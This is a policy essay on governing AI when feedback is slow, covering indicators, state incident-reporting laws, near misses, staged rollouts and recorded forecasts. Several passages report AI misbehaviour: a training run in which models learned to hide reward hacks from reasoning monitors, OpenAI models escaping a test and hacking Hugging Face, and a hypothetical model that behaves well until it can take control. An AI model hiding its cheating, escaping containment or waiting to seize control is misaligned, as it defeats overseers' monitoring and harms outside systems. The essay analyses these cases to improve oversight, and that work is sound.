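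Part of the effect occurs even when nobody cheats. If the true benefits of 100 safety techniques vary with a standard deviation of one point, and a test's errors also have a standard deviation of one point, the technique with the highest score will score about 3.5 points above average. Its true benefit will be only about 1.8 points above average, because test error usually raises the top score. A second, independent test would reveal the overestimate.

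Adaptation is harder to correct, because it changes the link between the measure and the outcome. An unusually clear example involves reward hacking, in which AI models sometimes find shortcuts during training that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Models often mention the shortcut in their written reasoning, so developers can look there for signs of cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

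According to Google's full report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

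Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen open discussion of shortcuts fall by 61% and concluded that the penalty was working. If the 26% rise reflects the real number of hacks, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. The number of silent hacks among them would have quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the fall in open discussion.

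Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Keeping the indicator out of training protects it only partly, because a developer who keeps discarding models with suspicious reasoning still selects for reasoning that looks clean.

### The measurement trap

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that this problem is worse for AI than in other fields. They point out that a school has to work out how to teach to a test, and teachers may refuse, whereas an AI model can adapt during training without anyone deciding that it should. Test questions also leak into training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4, so a higher score may mean that the model is more capable or only that it has seen the questions.

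Gasser and colleagues want an institution whose main job is to check whether measures still work. It would look for several warning signs:

- scores that suddenly reach the maximum
- leading models whose scores become hard to tell apart
- test results that improve while real-world results do not
- test material in the training data

They also recommend using several measures that constrain each other, employing evaluators with different incentives, and giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date unless someone shows that it still works. They cite the Hubble Space Telescope as an example of a missing cross-check. Its main mirror had the wrong shape but passed its tests because the testing instruments were badly calibrated and nobody used an effective independent check.

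Their claim that every measure decays under enough pressure is probably too strong. People can't easily fake a count of deaths, and a test with secret questions can last longer than a public one. Their proposals also have a drawback they do not discuss. The surrogate index works only if researchers have years of data linking the same indicator to later outcomes, and evaluators who replace a test every year to prevent gaming will never build up that data. They could preserve some of the record by running the old test alongside its replacement and keeping it out of training. But they would then have to keep running a test that developers may already have learned to pass, in order to find out when it stopped predicting later outcomes.

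### Monitoring while outcomes are unknown

Banks have long had to judge automated systems before the results are in. A customer may take weeks to report a fraudulent payment, so a bank does not know for some time whether its fraud detector made the right decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period, and proposes a score for how well the available evidence can still support decisions:

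score = A × (0.2 C + 0.3 F + 0.3 R + 0.2 P)

C is completeness, the share of recent decisions with known outcomes. F is freshness, which falls exponentially as the latest known outcomes get older. R is reliability, how accurately the evidence reflects what is happening, and P is how well the evidence represents current cases. All four range from 0 to 1. The multiplier A is 1 unless completeness or reliability falls below a minimum. For instance, if completeness is half the minimum, A halves the whole score, so fresh data can't make up for missing outcomes.

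Solozobov tested the approach on about 590,000 card transactions, hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days and adding artificial changes. Indirect indicators detected every change in the transactions themselves, but none of the changes where the transactions looked the same and only their link to fraud was different. No method based on the transactions alone could have detected those changes, because the transactions showed no sign of them. Fraudsters exploit this by making their payments resemble honest ones.

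The score fell quickly even without any change. By day 60 it was 0.418, below Solozobov's suggested minimum of 0.5. If the link to fraud had changed, the score was 0.242, but a bank in the blind period could not know that this lower figure applied. Each organisation would also have to adjust the suggested minimum to its own decisions.

AI regulators face the same blind spot over much longer periods. A new version of a chatbot might receive the same questions as the old one and get the same test scores, while its answers make more users dependent on it. Someone has to collect data on at least some real outcomes to find out whether the indicators still predict them.

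### Before a rule relies on an indicator

The medical and AI cases suggest four conditions. These are how three of the AI indicators measure up:

| Condition | METR's time horizons | Anthropic's research threshold | Shortcuts mentioned in written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It captures the main routes to a named harm | Weakly; access and safeguards matter too | Partly; faster research is only a step towards harm | Partly; models also cheat silently |
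| It has predicted the outcome in similar systems | Uncertain for real work, untested for disasters | Untested | Partly, by comparison with the solutions themselves |
| It changes early enough to act | Yes, if the response is quick | Yes, because it includes expectations | Often, since developers can read the reasoning during training |
| Those it judges can't easily move it without changing the outcome | Partly; developers train on similar tasks | No; the company makes the judgement | Only while training leaves the reasoning alone |

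Whether an indicator is early enough depends on how quickly those who must respond can act. The US Commerce Department took about eleven months to ban Nvidia's H800 chip after realising that it undermined the export controls. In eleven months, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows more than eightfold. To have a rule in force by the time models reached a horizon of 100 hours, a government that slow would have had to start when they reached about 12 hours. Public models have already passed that level.

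None of the three indicators meets every condition, but not every rule needs one that does. How strongly an indicator must be linked to the later outcome depends on how the rule uses it. A long time horizon is a reasonable trigger for an extra security audit, because a false alarm would waste only some money and a few weeks. Declaring a system safe requires a much stronger link, because any route to harm that the indicator misses goes unchecked. The patients in CAST had been judged safe in a similar way, because their heartbeats looked normal.

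A rule can also rely on an indicator for a limited time. It could specify which later outcome would confirm the link, require someone to measure that outcome, and lapse on a fixed date if nobody has. American regulators imposed a similar requirement when they granted cancer drugs accelerated approval, but they sometimes accepted another surrogate measure as confirmation. The rule would therefore have to state in advance that a better score on the same indicator does not count.

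## Can rules and research be designed to produce feedback sooner?

If a rule lapses unless someone confirms its indicator, people who want to keep it have to collect evidence they might otherwise never look for. Lawmakers can also introduce a rule in some places before others, schedule its revision, ask people to record forecasts of its effects, or require companies to report incidents.

### Incident reports in three American states

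Incident reporting shortens the detection delay. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The terms below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a summary of New York's RAISE Act by the risk-management publisher IRMI, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

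| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| State's first yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
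| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. None of these deadlines helps if the developer doesn't notice the incident. Outsiders also wait much longer than the state for information, because the reports are confidential in California and New York, and all three states' yearly summaries combine incidents and leave out names.

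In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Illinois uses the same four categories, so its shorter deadline would not have made a difference.

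OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It also disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Voluntary disclosures are useful, but they make a company that looks for problems and publishes them seem more dangerous than one that does neither.

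Audits address a different weakness, which is that outsiders can't easily check what companies publish. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for disclosures. Outsiders can notice a missing document more easily than they can judge the quality of a published one. For example, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised.

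In Illinois, an independent auditor will check whether each large developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so an audit could confirm that a company follows a weak plan. A technology trade group also objected that no national standards exist for such audits, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The 2028 start date leaves some time to develop standards.

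### Learning from near misses

The hack of Hugging Face was close to what safety specialists call a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not. A 1974 plane crash shows what can happen when news of a near miss doesn't spread between airlines. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

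The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response to this crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes the reporters' names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although crimes and accidents don't qualify. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

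Unlike this system, the state AI laws mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred, the reports go to the state that can punish the company, and reporting brings no immunity. The California and Illinois laws protect employees who reveal serious dangers, but those employees have to accuse their employer, whereas a pilot can admit a mistake. In *Agile AI governance*, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga recommend protecting AI companies that disclose problems early. They offer little evidence that this would work, and Banifatemi's employer sells AI monitoring. Aviation provides better evidence, at least that people report far more when they have little to fear.

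AI companies could not copy the system exactly. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so removing names from a report protects the reporter. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a description of an unusual failure might identify one of them.

Voluntary reports also can't be used to measure how common a danger is. If reports of a confusing runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or more pilots may have decided to report it. The system therefore helps people detect dangers sooner, but a change in the number of reports is still ambiguous. A regulator that wants to count events, perhaps to avoid a long wait for rare disasters, needs a compulsory reporting rule with a fixed definition of an event.

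People must also interpret near misses correctly. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than those who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the statistical risk.

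*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, but are more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. In other experiments, messages that stressed accountability and the importance of a project made NASA staff examine near misses more critically.

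A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the definition of an incident can matter. Suppose an official thinks a company's test environment is equally likely to be sound, with a 1% chance of a model escaping each year, or leaky, with a 50% chance. One escape in ten does serious harm. The risk of serious harm in a year is

0.5 × 1% × 0.1 + 0.5 × 50% × 0.1 = 2.55%

A model then escapes without doing serious harm. By Bayes' rule, the environment is now 98% likely to be leaky, so the official's estimate of the risk for the following year should almost double, to 4.9%. But if the law requires reports only of serious harm, the official will see a year without incidents and lower the estimate slightly, to about 2.5%.

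This assumes the official knows how often escapes do harm. If the official doesn't know, a harmless escape is also weak evidence that escapes are less dangerous than people feared, so some reassurance can be reasonable.

### Introducing a rule in stages

To learn whether a rule reduced incidents, a regulator needs both incident reports from companies and an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. It can estimate this roughly by introducing the rule in different places at different times and using the places that don't have it yet as a comparison.

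In 1998, Mexico staggered the start of Progresa, a programme that paid poor families whose children attended school, because the government could not afford to start everywhere at once. It randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation to begin immediately and the other 186 to begin more than a year later. School enrolment rose more in the villages that started first, and because the order was random, the programme was the likely cause.

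Researchers estimate the effect by subtracting one change from another:

effect = change with the rule − change without it

Suppose a country requires audits of AI hiring tools in half of its regions. In tests with matched fictional applications, the rate of discrimination falls from 20% to 12% in those regions and from 20% to 17% in the others. The estimated effect of the audits is −8 − (−3) = −5 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of the audited regions alone would have attributed the full 8-point drop to the audits.

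In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) want governments to make pilots, randomised trials and continuing measurement a normal part of using AI. They cite a 2025 survey in which 41% of American federal agencies were running small AI pilots, while only 8% were seeing results from mature programmes. But a pilot doesn't automatically produce evidence. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law firm that reportedly tried an AI assistant for over a year without rigorously measuring whether it improved productivity.

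Contracts can also prevent people from learning. One law school almost accepted a licence that banned any "test or review" of an AI system, and got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations. Banning such clauses would be an easy way to produce more evidence.

A regulatory sandbox is another way to start small. It lets a company try a new product on a limited number of real customers under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the EU AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI. Sandboxes can shorten the effect delay because the regulator sees real use before a full launch.

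The best-known evidence for sandboxes comes from *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), which found that companies entering Britain's sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. That suggests sandboxes reassure investors, but it doesn't show that regulators wrote better rules or that customers were safer. Companies also apply to join and regulators choose among them, so those admitted may be unusually careful. And if a product seriously harms one customer in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 customers has a 90% chance of showing no such harm.

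### Effects that cross borders

Developers sell the same models in every American state, so it is hard to learn what audits do by comparing Illinois, which requires them, with California, which does not. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that three states have in effect created a national standard.

If a rule has the same effect on every state where it applies, and a share s of that effect spreads to the states without it, a comparison between states will show

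estimated effect = (1 − s) × true effect

Suppose a state's rule prevents ten incidents there and eight in a similar state without the rule, because companies change their behavior in both. Comparing the two states will show a difference of only two incidents. If companies behave the same way in both, the comparison will show no difference, so even a very successful rule will appear to have no effect.

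Harms also cross state borders. A model that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a company in Texas, so a count of incidents by location is weak evidence of the effect of either state's law. Researchers could instead compare developers that the rule covers with those it does not. All three states impose heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Researchers often compare companies just above and just below such a limit, but too few developers are near this one for that to work well.

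The states can still learn from their differences if they compare agencies instead of companies. When a developer reports the same incident to California and Illinois, researchers could record what each agency asked, how long it took to act and whether it warned anyone else. A state could also vary the checks it runs. If Illinois randomly chose some models for a second, independent audit, it would learn how much the first auditors miss.

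Staged introduction works better for uses of AI whose effects stay in one place, such as tutoring in schools or scheduling in hospitals. Even there, if a rule prevents injuries, people in the later group will suffer some that it could have prevented. Choosing the order at random is easiest to defend when nobody yet knows whether the rule works, or when the government can't introduce it everywhere at once.

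### Do scheduled reviews change rules?

Lawmakers sometimes use a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a fixed date unless they renew it, to try to shorten the delay between getting evidence and acting on it. This forces a decision, but they can renew the law without looking at the evidence or let it expire for unrelated reasons.

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes a more demanding approach, in which a regulator commits in advance to revising a rule as knowledge improves and also works to produce that knowledge. Their survey of American environmental, health and safety regulation found the practice uncommon.

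Air quality is one of the clearest examples. Since 1977, American law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on major air pollutants every five years. When the EPA first limited fine particles in 1997, critics disputed the evidence, and Congress paid for a research programme to reduce the uncertainty. This is the record for particles since the original limits of 1971:

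| EPA decision | Years since the last one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 16 | New limits based on smaller particles |
| 1997 | 10 | First limits on fine particles |
| 2006 | 9 | Daily limit on fine particles cut from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre |
| 2012 | 6 | Yearly limit cut from 15 to 12 |
| 2020 | 8 | No change |
| 2024 | 3 | Yearly limit cut from 12 to 9 |

The reviews usually changed the rules, but they were late. Only the 2024 decision came within five years, and that was a new administration's reconsideration of the previous decision. The agency finished the 1997 review only after the American Lung Association sued it. A deadline for review is therefore much stronger if outsiders can enforce it in court.

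Reviews can also come too early. In 1994, the United States banned the sale of new large-capacity gun magazines and certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. People could keep and resell the millions they already owned. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, 2004) found no clear effect on gun violence, but noted that the old stock was still being used up and that the full effects might be years away. The law expired that September. The ban might have had little effect even with more time, but the ten years Congress allowed were too short to find out.

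Lawmakers can choose when to judge a rule's results by adding up the delays. Suppose companies get 12 months to prepare for an AI rule and need another six to change their products. It then takes 13 months for enough incidents to occur for a meaningful comparison, and three more to analyze them. The first useful review would come 34 months after adoption. Yearly reviews would happen twice before then, and tightening the rule each time would be a mistake because lawmakers couldn't yet tell whether the original rule was working.

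Earlier reviews can still find gaps in what a rule covers. California found, without years of data, that its definition of an incident had left out the hack of Hugging Face. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. It cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

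All this happened before SB 53's first scheduled review, due by January 2027. That review might not have revealed the problem, because it has to cover only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not what counts as an incident. In New York and Illinois, the agency can use its yearly report to recommend changes to any part of the law.

The wider reporting corrects a fault people have already observed. It is harder to tell whether the other recommendations over-correct, because nobody yet knows how well the existing duties work. The incidents may justify stronger rules anyway, but if California adopts all the recommendations at once, it will struggle to learn which ones helped.

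### Forecasts on the record

A review may settle little if people can reinterpret any result to fit what they already believed. Recording forecasts beforehand makes this harder. A common way to score them is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always gives 50% scores 0.25 every time. If someone believes the true probability is q, their expected score is

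q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p = q, so forecasters do best by giving their honest opinion.

In 2022, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recorded forecasts of some of the largest risks. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the risks for several time periods, then exchanged arguments for months and could revise their answers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The arguments did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

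Participants also forecast events that would happen sooner, and by 2025 the organisers could check some of them. AI had progressed faster than most had expected. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to the results that AI achieved:

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
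| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One mistake about the general pace of AI could have caused all four failures, so they shouldn't be counted as independent. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions the organisers could check, including those on other subjects.

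The results also do not show which group was closer to the truth about extinction. The organisers found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. Someone can underestimate AI's mathematical ability and still be right that people will keep AI under control. The results give good reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow progress, but much less reason to adopt a particular estimate of the probability of disaster.

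### Defining failure in advance

Regulators and researchers can use the same method on their own work by writing down what would count as failure, and when, before they see any results. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they registered forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour before its release. These two examples use invented thresholds:

| | Alignment researcher | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
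| Claim | A training method reduces deception, and the reduction lasts | Yearly audits make developers fix security weaknesses |
| Measure | Deception on secret tests written by another team | Serious weaknesses still open six months after an audit |
| Failure | Less than half of the reduction remains after further training | More than 30% are still open |
| Date | Three months after the first result | December 2029 |
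| If it fails | Stop counting the method as evidence that a model is safe | Give inspectors the power to set deadlines for repairs |

Before collecting the data, the audits' supporters and critics should each record how likely they think the audits are to fail. If supporters say 20% and critics say 60%, a failure should triple the odds that the critics are right (60/20 = 3), and a success should double the odds that the supporters are right (80/40 = 2). If both say 30%, neither result can help decide between them, and they should look for another measure.

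Saying in advance which results would count against each view would have helped in the dispute over DeepSeek, where neither side had done so. It can't prevent every argument, because companies may report weaknesses as fixed without fixing them, and an unexpected event may make the chosen measure irrelevant. Someone independent should therefore judge the result, and anyone who wants to change the measure should have to explain why before seeing the data.

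### Harms too severe for trial and error

Near misses are probably the most useful source of feedback on disasters that no one could accept even once. Nuclear regulators depend on them because, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* points out, severe reactor accidents are extremely rare. After a serious fault, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the probability that it would have led to core damage. If three faults in a year had probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 200, the total would be 0.008 expected accidents, which the regulator could track without waiting for a meltdown.

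Engineers can make such estimates because they know which pumps and valves would also have to fail. No one has a comparable model of how an AI system's escape from a test could become a catastrophe. AI regulators could still count escapes, thefts of model weights and failed shutdowns, and investigate each one. But a model that behaves well until it has a real chance of taking control would produce no near misses, so a lack of reports would not be evidence against that danger.

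Staged introduction can't directly test protection against a catastrophe, but it can test parts of that protection. For example, a company could randomly assign different containment systems to harmless test models and record which systems its own red team can break. Forecasters can also be scored on how well they predict the results of these tests.

Sunset clauses are a poor fit for rules against rare disasters. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that five years will pass without one, even if the rule against it is useless. Lawmakers might then let a good rule expire because nothing had happened. A safer design would keep the rule in force during a scheduled review and require evidence before anyone weakens it, although a useless rule could then last for decades.

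Another way to deal with late feedback is to prepare for emergencies so that decisions take less time when one begins. California's proposed shutdown power could reduce the decision delay to hours, but only if officials have agreed beforehand what would justify a shutdown and companies have practised carrying one out.
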